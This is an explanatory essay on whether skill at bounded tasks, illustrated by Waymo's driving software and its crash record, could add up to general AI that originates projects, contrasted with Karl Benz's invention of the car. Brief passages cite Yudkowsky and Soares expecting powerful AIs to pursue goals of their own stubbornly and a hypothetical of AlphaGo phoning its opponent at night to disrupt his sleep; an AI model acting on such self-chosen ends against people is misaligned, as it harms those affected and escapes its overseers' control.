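# Driving a car and deciding to build one: bounded skills, self-chosen projects and the case for general AI

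## The distinction and the claim it bears on

Narrow AI is software that works in one limited domain, such as chess or driving. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), could learn a broad range of tasks, roughly as a person can. The wiki entry *Narrow AI* on GreaterWrong treats the two as ends of a scale, with the language models behind today's chatbots somewhere in between.

Driving software sits near the narrow end. A passenger enters an address, and the software steers, brakes and changes lanes until the car arrives. People have already decided where the car should go, what counts as a good trip and which manoeuvres the software may use. By contrast, someone who decides to build a car in a world without cars has to see that one would be worth having, work out what it should be, invent the parts that nobody sells and carry on for years with no score to measure progress.

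Driving to an address is a *bounded task* because the goal, the permitted actions and the measure of success are all set before the system starts. Building a car is a *project*, a long undertaking in which the builder works out the goal, the plan and the test of success partly along the way. Software has become very good at many bounded tasks. It is much less clear whether enough of that skill adds up to the ability to take on projects, and people who argue about this often argue about several questions at once.

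### Breadth, origination and standing purposes

It helps to ask separately how many tasks a system can do or learn (breadth), who picks its goal (origination), and whether it keeps its own goals from one task to the next (standing purposes).

Breadth can mean the range of tasks a system can already do or the range it can learn to do, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) sorts definitions of AGI partly by this difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate a similar contrast with two drivers in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alice, new in town, memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid the rush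 hour, and perhaps even lay out the streets of another town. A system that has memorised ten thousand routes can do many tasks but is still in Alice's position. Beth has more *generality*, which means the range of unfamiliar tasks a system can learn to do, not the number it already does.

Origination is about *goal-setting*, or picking a state of affairs to aim at when nobody has named one. Driving software does pick small goals, such as getting into the left lane before a turn, but these are *instrumental goals*, which a system pursues because they help it reach something else. A *final goal* is one that it pursues for its own sake. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no agreed meaning for "agent", but neither the OpenAI definition nor the Anthropic definition they quote has the system deciding what is worth doing. OpenAI describes agents that "independently accomplish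 tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic describes a model that keeps control over *how* it accomplishes tasks.

A *standing purpose* is a final goal that a system keeps across different tasks, prompts and users. A system can come up with projects without having a standing purpose. A consultant, for example, can think up a new product for every client and care about none of them a year later. The consultant has other purposes, but the quality of the ideas need not depend on them. A beaver is the reverse case. It builds dams all its life without being assigned to, but it can learn little else.

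Common definitions of AGI don't clearly separate choosing a goal from achieving one. The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, an early book on the subject, requires "autonomous self-control" along with the ability to solve varied problems and learn new ones. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares company definitions. Google's requires AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, while OpenAI's requires "autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that never chose a goal could meet Google's definition, and might meet OpenAI's, depending on how "autonomous" is interpreted. Even Lassiter and Bent, who separate autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time, put forming an objective and achieving it under the same heading, so a system that only achieves objectives can appear to do both.

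### The scaling claim, step by step

Most of the current argument is about *language models*. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that learns to predict text. In *pretraining*, developers adjust these values to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of writing. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An *agent* here means a model that acts over many steps towards a goal and chooses the steps itself. It usually works inside a *harness*, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns.

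The *scaling claim* is that adding training and tasks turns bounded skills into general intelligence and, in its strongest form, into a system with standing purposes. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Systems master more and more bounded tasks.
2. With enough breadth, they become able to learn new tasks.
3. Systems that can learn new tasks can also originate projects and carry them through.
4. They do so for ends of their own.

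Few people assert the whole chain in this form. The futurist Ray Kurzweil came close to asserting the early part in 2005, when he predicted that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow". But in that passage, quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), he was counting on new algorithms and on combinations of methods as well as scale. Yudkowsky and Soares assert something like the end of the chain in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another page on the *If Anyone Builds It* site. They expect powerful AIs to have their own goals and to pursue them stubbornly, because stubbornness is useful for so many tasks, but they do not claim that scale alone will produce such systems.

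Each step can fail while the others hold. Mastery of bounded tasks, for example, could stall because breadth takes energy. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with finite energy does better by using it on a few tasks than by spreading it over all of them. They rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every problem. But that result averages over all possible problems, and the problems people care about are a small and rather orderly subset, so it seems a weak reason to expect a stall in practice.

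A growing list of mastered tasks may still be a list like Alice's. In a talk on common fallacies about AI progress, included in the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questioned the assumption that a chess computer's intelligence lies on a continuum with a person's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, with no natural way to weight these into a single score, so excellent results on one type of task do not justify conclusions about the rest. Likewise, a silly mistake that no human would make does not show that a system lacks broad ability.

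A system might also learn any task that someone sets it and still be bad at projects. Benchmarks mostly reward work on well-specified problems, which Fletcher and Khan call "closed worlds", whereas human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict and information is partial. Someone who wants to build the first car faces those conditions from the start, and we can't tell from high scores in closed worlds whether a system could cope with them.

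Finally, ability might arrive without purposes. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technology, has proposed that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) says these would "just sit around algorithmically mapping inputs to outputs" in a specific domain. It argues in support that nobody has a reason to write one program that both translates and plays Go. That argument looks weaker now that a single language model translates, writes code and does much else. But even a model that broad could have no purposes of its own and just answer what people ask of it. The argument that skill at long projects brings wants with it needs separate treatment.

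### Telling a difference in kind from a difference of degree

People often say that building a car is "a different kind of thing" from driving one, which is hard to test without a definition. Here, two capacities differ *in kind* if no amount of the first is enough to produce the second without a further component, and *in degree* if more of the first is enough.

Researchers could test whether the difference is one of degree or kind by comparing models that differ in how much bounded-task training they have had and in as little else as possible. Each model would use the same harness and get the same open brief, such as finding a problem worth a year's work and starting on it. If the results improve as the training increases, that favours a difference of degree. If scores on bounded tasks rise while results on the open brief stay flat, and the open-brief results then jump when developers add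 something such as lasting memory or a way to keep learning after training, that favours a difference in kind.

The test has some awkward edges:

- A flat line never proves that the next tenfold increase will do nothing. It counts for more when the bounded scores are already near their ceiling.
- "More training" can smuggle in the missing piece. If developers start to reward models for choosing their own year-long projects, they are training the second capacity directly, and any improvement says little about bounded tasks.
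- A difference in kind need not be a large obstacle. On the *If Anyone Builds It* site, Yudkowsky and Soares list the possibilities for what separates current models from human-like generality: a little more scale, one clever and "incredibly stupid" invention, or four more breakthroughs. They add that nobody knows which. The one invention would close a difference in kind, and it could come next year, while a difference of degree could need more data than exists.

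The gap between two abilities also depends on which two are compared. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *General intelligence* on GreaterWrong gives two deliberately silly extremes. Driving red cars is a tiny step from driving blue ones, because the computation is nearly the same, and a developer would have to add special features to stop a system that can do one from doing the other. At the other extreme, playing tic-tac-toe doesn't require human-like intelligence. For the car-builder, the useful question is how much of the underlying work driving and inventing share, and surface resemblance is a poor guide to that in either direction.

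### Pinker and Aaronson

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the sceptical case clearly in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He argues that this definition is empty until someone specifies the goal, since a basketball strategy that is clever for winning is stupid for throwing the game. In his view, goals themselves are neither intelligent nor unintelligent, and something outside the system has to build them in. He sees no reason to care whether the best autonomous driver would also make a good babysitter. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future will bring no all-purpose power, "just better and better gadgets".

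Aaronson concedes that he has no definition of general intelligence and instead offers an existence proof based on an imagined computer simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Almost anyone would call that superintelligent, so whether such a thing can exist is a question for engineers and not for philosophers. Pinker replies that Einstein was not brilliant in many areas (his remedy for world conflict was a world government), that a constant speed-up barely helps with a search through exponentially many theories, and that faster thinking does not make experiments run faster. Aaronson has the stronger argument about the search, because the simulation is assumed to have Einstein's knack for shortcuts as well as the extra speed. Pinker's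 point about experiments stands, and it matters for anyone who has to build a physical machine.

They continued the debate the next month in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker compared "superintelligence" to "superpower", a word that bundles flight, strength and X-ray vision although no single physiology could supply them all. He noted that driving alone, with a simple goal and three degrees of freedom, remained unsolved after years of heavy investment. Aaronson replied by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who scoffs at the idea of one machine for music, letters, accounts and calendars. Although each job was hard, the sceptic would have been wrong to think that no single device could do them all.

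The computer example exposes a gap in Pinker's argument. Even if every use of intelligence needs a goal, one mechanism can serve many goals. Some of his evidence is also out of date. He remarked in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to answer email or draft legal briefs, but people now use its successors for both. Aaronson's Einstein doesn't support the scaling claim, however, because the simulation copies a human being, including his curiosity and ambition. It shows that a machine could have breadth, come up with its own projects and keep its own purposes, but not whether more training on bounded tasks would ever lead to such a machine.

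In a recent argument related to Pinker's view, Goldfeder and colleagues deny that even humans have general intelligence. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays poorly compared with programs that are not especially hard to write. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk object that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of any of them. This disagreement matters little for the car-builder. Building a car takes the ability to learn what the job turns out to need, and Goldfeder and colleagues, who object mostly to the word "general", also want AI research to aim at learning new tasks quickly.

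### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that human intelligence is far from universal and that nobody has a mature theory of generality. But they hold that generality comes in degrees, and that some methods of thought are much more general than others. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could not even play checkers. A variant of the method behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, also broke records in chess and excelled at Atari games, but it could not drive to the store for milk.

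The AlphaGo case supports a bit less than it may seem to. Only the method transferred from Go to chess, and people set it up for each new game. Yudkowsky himself writes in his wiki entry that AlphaGo plans only among legal Go moves. Phoning its human opponent at night to disrupt his sleep would also raise its chance of winning, but AlphaGo could not do this because it had no way to learn about phones or people.

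Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from comparing humans with other animals. Bees are born able to build hives and beavers to build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a giant dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Humans are better than chimpanzees at a very wide range of tasks that evolution never selected for, from building moon rockets to number theory, and he infers that these tasks must share much of their underlying cognitive work. This is strong evidence that general learning ability exists, but weaker evidence about how to produce it, since evolution did not produce humans by training them on a growing list of bounded tasks.

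Both sides agree that humans got their goals from evolution, but they disagree about whether training can give machines goals that no engineer chose. Pinker says that natural selection built a set of goals into humans, among them comfort, status, curiosity and the welfare of loved ones, and he sees no reason why a tool would develop a lust for domination by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans evolved goals because pursuing goals stubbornly is useful, and they expect training to have the same effect on machines. Pinker's premise that goals have to come from outside the system does not settle the disagreement, because training comes from outside the system too.

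## How a driving system works and what people decide for it

In a driverless taxi, it is fairly easy to trace each goal to the people who supplied it. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs these taxis in several American cities and has described in some detail how they work.

### One trip, step by step

A passenger enters an address, and a navigation program turns it into a route. From then on the car repeats the same loop many times a second:

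1. It senses its surroundings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures three-dimensional shapes with lasers, and radar tracks speed through rain and fog.
2. It combines these signals with a detailed stored map to build a picture of the scene, with lanes, lights, vehicles and people in their places.
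3. It predicts where the other road users will be over the next few seconds.
4. It compares possible paths and chooses one.
5. It converts that path into steering, acceleration and braking.

The fourth step looks most like a decision. In the textbook version, a planner gives every candidate path a cost and takes the path with the lowest total:

cost = (a × seconds lost) + (b × chance of collision) + (c × discomfort) + (d × rule violations)

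The letters are weights for how much each item matters compared with the others. Suppose a van has double-parked on a narrow two-way street and another car is approaching. In this invented example, the penalties are 1 for each second lost, 50,000 for a collision that is certain to happen, 2 for each point of discomfort and 10 for crossing the centre line.

| Option | Seconds lost | Chance of collision | Discomfort | Line crossings | Total cost |
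|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the van leaves | 60 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 60.05 |
| Pass at once, ahead of the oncoming car | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 67 |
| Let the oncoming car go by, then pass | 11 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 23.5 |

The car waits for the oncoming vehicle to go by and then passes the van, for a total of 11 + 0.5 + 2 + 10 = 23.5. If engineers raised the weight on crossing the line from 10 to 50, that option would total 63.5 and the car would stay behind the van. If they instead cut the collision weight to 5,000, passing immediately would total 22, slightly less than waiting, and the car would pull out in front of the oncoming traffic. The planner correctly finds the lowest total in each case, but the weights the engineers set determine whether the car drives timidly, sensibly or recklessly.

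Prediction matters as well. If the van is about to leave in five seconds, waiting costs only about 5 and becomes the best option.

### What changes when a network learns to drive

Engineers used to build separate modules for seeing, predicting and planning. Separate modules make faults easier to find, but each one passes on only what its designers expected the next one to need. In *end-to-end* driving, one neural network learns the whole process, from sensor data to planned path.

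*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of this kind, built at Waymo on top of Gemini, Google's general model for text and images. The network receives camera images, the car's recent positions and a command from the navigation program, such as "turn left", and writes out, as text, the coordinates the car should pass through over the next few seconds. The basic version is trained only to predict where the car in each recording went.

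The network learns its trade-offs from the recorded driving, including how much room to leave a cyclist and how long to wait behind a van, so nobody has to set a penalty of 50,000 for a collision. But developers use explicit scores again when they add reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how its driving software receives rewards and penalties in simulation. A separate program, the Critic, looks for poor driving by checking safety, legality, progress and comfort, which are close to the four terms in the van example.

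Waymo's taxis run on several components rather than a pure end-to-end network. One component reacts quickly, a slower one interprets unusual scenes, and a third turns their output into predictions and possible paths. A separate validation layer then checks each path against physical limits and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, argues that competitors take risks by relying on single end-to-end systems, since even the best models "still hallucinate", or produce false output. He is not a neutral judge, because Waymo has spent more than 15 years on its own approach. Still, it seems easier to check a proposed path against a list of nearby objects than to work out what a very large network will do.

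### What people settle before the car moves

SAE International's engineering standard J3016 defines the *dynamic driving task*, the job the software does, as everything that someone must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not scheduling trips or choosing destinations. The *operational design domain* is the conditions that engineers designed the system for, such as particular places, road types, weather and times of day.

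Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the standard's scale. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains that a vehicle at this level is entirely responsible for the driving task within specified conditions, and no human driver has to be present.

The two definitions leave a lot for people to settle:

- The passenger picks the destination.
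- The company picks the cities and roads, and the weather in which it will offer rides.
- Legislators write the traffic rules, and engineers decide how the software should apply them.
- Company staff decide what counts as good driving and when a new version is safe enough to release.
- Engineers choose the vehicle, its sensors and its computer. If the car has a blind spot, the software cannot design another camera.

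People also choose the measures the software improves on, and the software has no part in that choice. The Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, Waymo generates better alternatives, and the driving software trains on them. The new version goes on the road only after passing simulation tests and a safety review.

This is why a trip is a bounded task, even though the car makes thousands of small choices. Someone who wants to build the first car also has to settle most of the items on the list, with no traffic records to learn from.

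### Rare situations and remote staff

The arrangement works worst in situations that nobody planned for. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be empty, so a planner that only looks for free space might drive past, when the sensible response is to turn round or take another route. A police officer's hand signals are also difficult to interpret, because their meaning depends on the scene.

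Simulation helps with some of this. Waymo (2026) has built a simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes, and uses it to create events such as tornadoes, floods and encounters with elephants. Engineers can also change the weather in a recorded drive or test whether the car could have gone ahead instead of yielding. But practice with a simulated elephant is useful only if it moves roughly as a real one would, and the fleet has encountered very few real elephants that engineers could compare it with.

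Sometimes people reduce the operational design domain instead. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars operated around construction sites, according to *Data*, an article from a Tucson news site. Federal records showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company apparently did not wait for a crash there.

People also help during trips. J3016 distinguishes *remote driving*, in which a distant person operates the vehicle, from *remote assistance*, in which a distant person gives information or advice while the software keeps driving. Teoh and colleagues note that Waymo uses remote assistance. If a car were stuck behind the van, for example, a remote worker could look at the camera images and tell it that the van's driver had gone indoors.

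The federal crash database doesn't separate the two kinds of help, and companies fill in the forms differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo enters "none" as the operator of its driverless cars, while Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, entered a remote operator. Crash rates for "driverless" cars therefore reflect the software and any human advice it received, and they don't show how much of the performance depends on that advice.

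### The safety record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below Waymo's human baseline of 3.77. Their rate of crashes that caused serious injury or death was 95% below the baseline.

The company also breaks injury crashes down by type. The baseline column below shows how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

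| Type of injury crash | Human baseline | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The weakest result is for rear-end crashes, which is what we'd expect if many of them involve somebody else driving into a Waymo car.

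The baseline comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also corrects for the estimated 32% that are never reported to the police. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers that uses a version of this method. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human baseline (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). No crash type was significantly more common than in that baseline.

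Teoh and colleagues instead read the companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, but that figure is based on only two crashes. In Austin, their overall crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, on a small sample. The study is not yet peer-reviewed and its judgements are subjective, but it comes from outside the company and supports the same conclusion.

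Comparing injuries is also difficult because an empty taxi has no occupants to hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang, who used a language model to classify crash descriptions from all operators, found that at least one person was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, against 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Empty cars still matter for new data because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

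Some critics think the comparison is unfair to people. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that, because the human baseline includes many old cars and distracted drivers, the comparison mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data weaken this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the analysis compared Waymo with human drivers in the latest generation of cars. However, the insurer Swiss Re did the analysis with Waymo, so it isn't independent evidence.

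Infobae also quotes Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who warns that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down traffic jams and odd failures. If safety is measured in crashes per mile, a car that stops in the middle of a junction and holds up a fire engine may count as perfectly safe.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than average human drivers on the roads where they operate. IIHS president David Harkey also calls the cars safer, but only "on a limited scale", in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The exact size of the advantage is less certain, and the figures do not apply to other companies or to places with heavy snow.

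### Which way skill has travelled

The best-documented transfer of ability so far is from general models into cars. If bounded skills added up to general ability, we might also hope to see driving skill spread to other work.

Hwang and colleagues trained one version of EMMA from Gemini's existing weights and another from random weights, then had both predict a car's path over the next three seconds. The version that started from Gemini was off by 0.32 metres on average, and the other by 0.37 metres. Gemini's earlier training therefore cut the error by about 14%.

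That is evidence of transfer, but the effect was small and the test was easy. The dataset contained about six hours of driving. A much simpler network that used only the car's own motion, with no view of the road, had an error of 0.35 metres, which was better than the version of EMMA that had cameras but no general training. The Gemini version's error also fell, to 0.29 metres, when the researchers first trained it on Waymo's much larger internal collection of driving data.

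Learning one driving task can also help with others. A single EMMA model trained to plan paths, detect objects and map lanes did better at all three than models trained on one of them alone. In a separate test, the model's planning improved by up to 6.7% when it named important objects, described their behaviour and stated a driving decision before giving a path. Adding a general description of the scene did not improve its planning.

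EMMA was a research model. It could not combine its camera images with lidar or radar, and it needed more computing power than conventional driving models. Its successors at Waymo give the general model a narrower job. The component that recognises the burning car draws on Gemini's knowledge of the world, but Waymo says models of this type are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own. Faster networks with access to all the sensors handle control. The simulator also began as a general model, since Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos before Waymo adapted it to driving. Outside Waymo, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is part of work that trains general vision-language models to produce driving actions as well as descriptions.

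The version of EMMA that started from random values learned only to drive, and the experiment measured only how well it drove. Researchers could easily design a fair test of whether such training helps with other work. They could retrain the network to guide a warehouse robot and see whether it learned faster than a new network. It probably would, because judging distance and anticipating movement are useful in both jobs. There is much less reason to expect a head start in drafting a contract or designing an engine, because few driving records contain the knowledge those tasks require.

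General ability could still develop from bounded tasks even if the asymmetry were clear. Gemini learned from far more varied material than any driving log contains, so the asymmetry may reflect the breadth of the training data rather than anything special about driving. Language models provide better evidence on this question because they train on many kinds of task at once.

### Is driving as narrow as it looks?

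One could object that driving is a poor example of a narrow skill because it requires some understanding of other people. A good driver has to notice that a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, that another driver is waving her through, or that a child may follow a ball into the road.

The objection holds for difficult cases. Hwang and colleagues wanted EMMA to judge, among other things, that a pedestrian looking towards the road might be preparing to cross. Waymo would have less use for Gemini if lane markings and distances were enough for driving.

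It's harder to say how much understanding ordinary driving takes. Caution could explain part of the large drop in intersection crashes, so the drop doesn't prove that the cars understand people well. Jang found that in crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, the driverless car was already standing still in 42% of cases, compared with 5% for human-driven cars in the same position. A car that stops whenever it is unsure can avoid hitting people without understanding much about what they want.

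Even if the best driving requires a broad understanding of people, and so isn't a very narrow skill, it is still a bounded task. The software has to infer what a pedestrian intends because that affects the car's path over the next few seconds. It doesn't have to determine whether the pedestrian would be better off with a footbridge, or whether the passenger needed a car at all. The inventor of the car also has to understand people, but must work out what they would want from a machine they have never seen, and nobody supplies that answer the way a passenger gives the software a destination.

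## What it takes to decide on a car and build one

Karl Benz, an engineer in Mannheim, built the first practical petrol car in 1885 and applied for a patent on it in January 1886. Nobody had assigned him the project. His own accounts and the surviving car document it from the first idea to roadside repairs.

It helps to break a project like his into eight steps, though they overlap and people often have to go back to an earlier one.

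| Step | What comes in | What goes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a want or an opening | Experience of how things are, and some idea of what has become possible | A sense that something could be better | Nobody notices, or nobody else shares the want |
| Choosing an end | Several openings, limited time | One aim | The aim is out of reach or not worth reaching |
| Writing a specification | The aim | Requirements that someone can check | The requirements are wrong, or too rigid too early |
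| Dividing the work | The requirements | Smaller problems | Parts work alone but clash together |
| Inventing missing parts | A problem with no known solution | A part that works | No solution turns up, or one existed all along |
| Getting money and people | A promise | Time, materials and skills | The money runs out first |
| Testing | A version of the product | Faults and surprises | The test is too gentle |
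| Revising or giving up | Test results | A new design, a new aim or a stop | People quit too early or hold on too long |

In driving, engineers and managers take nearly all of these steps on the software's behalf.

### From a bicycle to a specification

In 1867 a friend of Benz's bought a bicycle, kept falling off it and wanted to get rid of it. Benz took it and needed two weeks of hard practice to master it, he writes in his memoirs, in a passage reprinted by German History in Documents and Images. The bicycle eventually rotted, but the idea of travelling without horses stayed with him. He concluded that the vehicle he wanted should be as comfortable as a coach and that an engine had to replace muscle.

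Benz was about eighty when he published this, so the story may be tidier than the events. The idea of a vehicle that moved by itself was much older than his bicycle. As a schoolboy he had got a model steam carriage from 1775 running, according to *Kultur & Technik* (1986), the magazine of the Deutsches Museum in Munich, which owns his first car. By the 1880s, it had become more plausible that someone might be able to build a useful self-propelled vehicle.

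In a handwritten CV from 1900, Benz says that he founded his workshop, with six or seven workers, so that he could eventually build such vehicles. He would build them only if other machines earned enough to pay for the hobby, because he expected no profit from it. By his account, selling engines was an instrumental goal that served his aim of building a car.

Benz then had to turn "a carriage without horses" into requirements an engineer could check. Steam engines were too heavy for the power they gave, and nobody could store electricity well enough. That left an engine burning liquid fuel. The gas engines of the day, including the ones he sold, weighed 260 to 570 kilograms per horsepower, and he needed 100 or less. His first car had an engine of 0.75 horsepower, according to Mercedes-Benz Group's *The original "Benz Patent Motor Car", 1886*. At the old ratios, that engine would have weighed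 roughly 195 to 430 kilograms.

### Dividing the work and inventing the missing parts

Benz designed the engine and the vehicle as a single construction, according to Mercedes-Benz, although he could have put an engine into an ordinary carriage. He still had to work on the parts one at a time, and details recorded by the Deutsches Museum show that some needed much more invention than others.

| Part | What already existed | What Benz did |
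|---|---|---|
| Engine | Heavy four-stroke engines for factories, which Nikolaus Otto had made practical in 1876 | Built one with about a quarter of the weight for the same power |
| Cooling | Running water from a supply too large for a light vehicle to carry | Let the water boil and partly condense, with a refill about every 12 kilometres |
| Ignition | Battery ignition, in use on gas engines since 1860 | Tried for years to replace the batteries with a dynamo, and failed |
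| Differential, which lets the driven wheels turn at different speeds | In use on steam carriages since 1828 | Reused the version from a steam vehicle he had designed as a trainee |
| Wheels | Wire-spoked bicycle wheels | Bought the rims from a bicycle firm in Frankfurt |
| Steering | A system for pivoting each front wheel separately, invented in Munich in 1816 | Had never heard of it, so he used a single front wheel |

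The parts affected each other in ways that were hard to foresee. The bicycle wheels turned out to be too weak for a motor vehicle on the roads of the time, so on later three-wheelers Benz used wooden wheels with iron tyres. These made the car heavier, so it needed a stronger engine. The single front wheel also made the car hard to steer, because it bounced over the loose stones between the ruts where the back wheels ran.

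Some of his worries were mistaken. He laid the flywheel flat because he feared that an upright one would make the car hard to steer. This made the engine so awkward to start by hand that people had to push the car until it fired. He turned the flywheel upright in 1892–93, after experience had taught him that this would not hinder steering.

Benz's money came mainly from his factory engines, whose success gave him time to work on the car. His wife Bertha had also taken her dowry early and put it into his company. For years the family was at times very poor, according to *First car journey in the world*, an article from the German patent office (DPMA). Two partners joined the company in 1883.

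Benz also needed some luck with the law. The Deutz engine company held the patent on the four-stroke engine and no longer granted licences. Benz's patent application mentioned a small gas engine of any type, probably so that it would not depend on the Deutz patent. A court struck down the four-stroke claim on 30 January 1886, the day after Benz applied. If the court had upheld the claim, he might have had a working car that he was not allowed to sell.

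### What the 1888 journey revealed

Benz first tested the car on short runs in the factory yard, which exposed weaknesses in the engine and the frame. He drove it in public in July 1886, but it drew little interest because people didn't think it was practical.

In August 1888 Bertha Benz took an improved model and set off with their two teenage sons for her home town of Pforzheim, roughly 100 kilometres away. She didn't tell Karl, who would not have allowed it. The accounts by DPMA and the National Motor Museum in Britain describe what went wrong:

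- Fuel ran low, and there was nowhere to buy any. She got ligroin, a petroleum product sold for cleaning, from a pharmacist in Wiesloch.
- The fuel line clogged, and she cleared it with a hatpin. She repaired the ignition with a garter.
- A blacksmith helped her mend the chain.
- The wooden brake blocks wore down, so she had a cobbler nail leather onto them.
- The engine could not climb some hills. One son steered while she and the other pushed.
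- They had to stop every few kilometres to find cooling water.

Later tellings may have embellished the details of the hatpin and garter, but the list still shows what testing does when nobody has written the test in advance. Engineers could have found the worn brakes with a long enough run round the yard, but the fuel problem lay outside the car, in a country with no petrol stations. Bertha tested whether the car could take a person somewhere she wanted to go, which was a better measure of what it was for than Karl's check that it ran.

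She suggested an extra gear for hills, and Karl added one. That year the car won a gold medal at an exhibition in Munich, where people could see it driven on the streets. In Paris in 1889 it stood among horse carriages, nobody drove it, and it attracted little attention.

Benz found it harder to know when to give up on an approach. He never got the dynamo ignition to work, but he could use batteries instead with little loss. In 1901 and 1902 his sales fell alarmingly, partly because his rival Daimler had brought out the better Mercedes. Benz wanted to keep to his own designs, quarrelled with the other managers and left the board. Much the same persistence had produced the car fifteen years earlier, and he had no score by which to judge whether to persist this time.

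### Simon's answer: turn a vague problem into clear ones

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that projects do not call for a special kind of thinking.

Simon calls a problem *well structured* to the extent that it meets conditions like these:

1. There is a definite test for a solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and everything in between.
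3. The solver knows which moves are possible.
4. All the knowledge that might help fits into the same representation.
5. If the solver acts on the real world, its predictions of the results are accurate.
6. All this takes a practical amount of computing.

An *ill-structured* problem falls short on one or more of these. Almost every real problem is ill-structured, including some that look tidy. Choosing one chess move can be well structured if "best" means the highest score on some formula, but a whole game is not, because each reply from the opponent changes the problem. Driving seems similar, because the planner has a clear sum to minimise at each moment, but the numbers in it keep changing with conditions on the street.

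Simon's main example is an architect who has to design a house. The client provides a few wishes and a budget (which, he remarks, the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2), and there is no list of all possible houses to search. The architect gets by in a kind of loop:

1. He works on a small problem that is clear enough to solve, such as choosing a heating system.
2. Something in the half-finished design reminds him of a fact or requirement, for example how cold the winters get.
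3. The reminder changes the problem, and he carries on with the new version.

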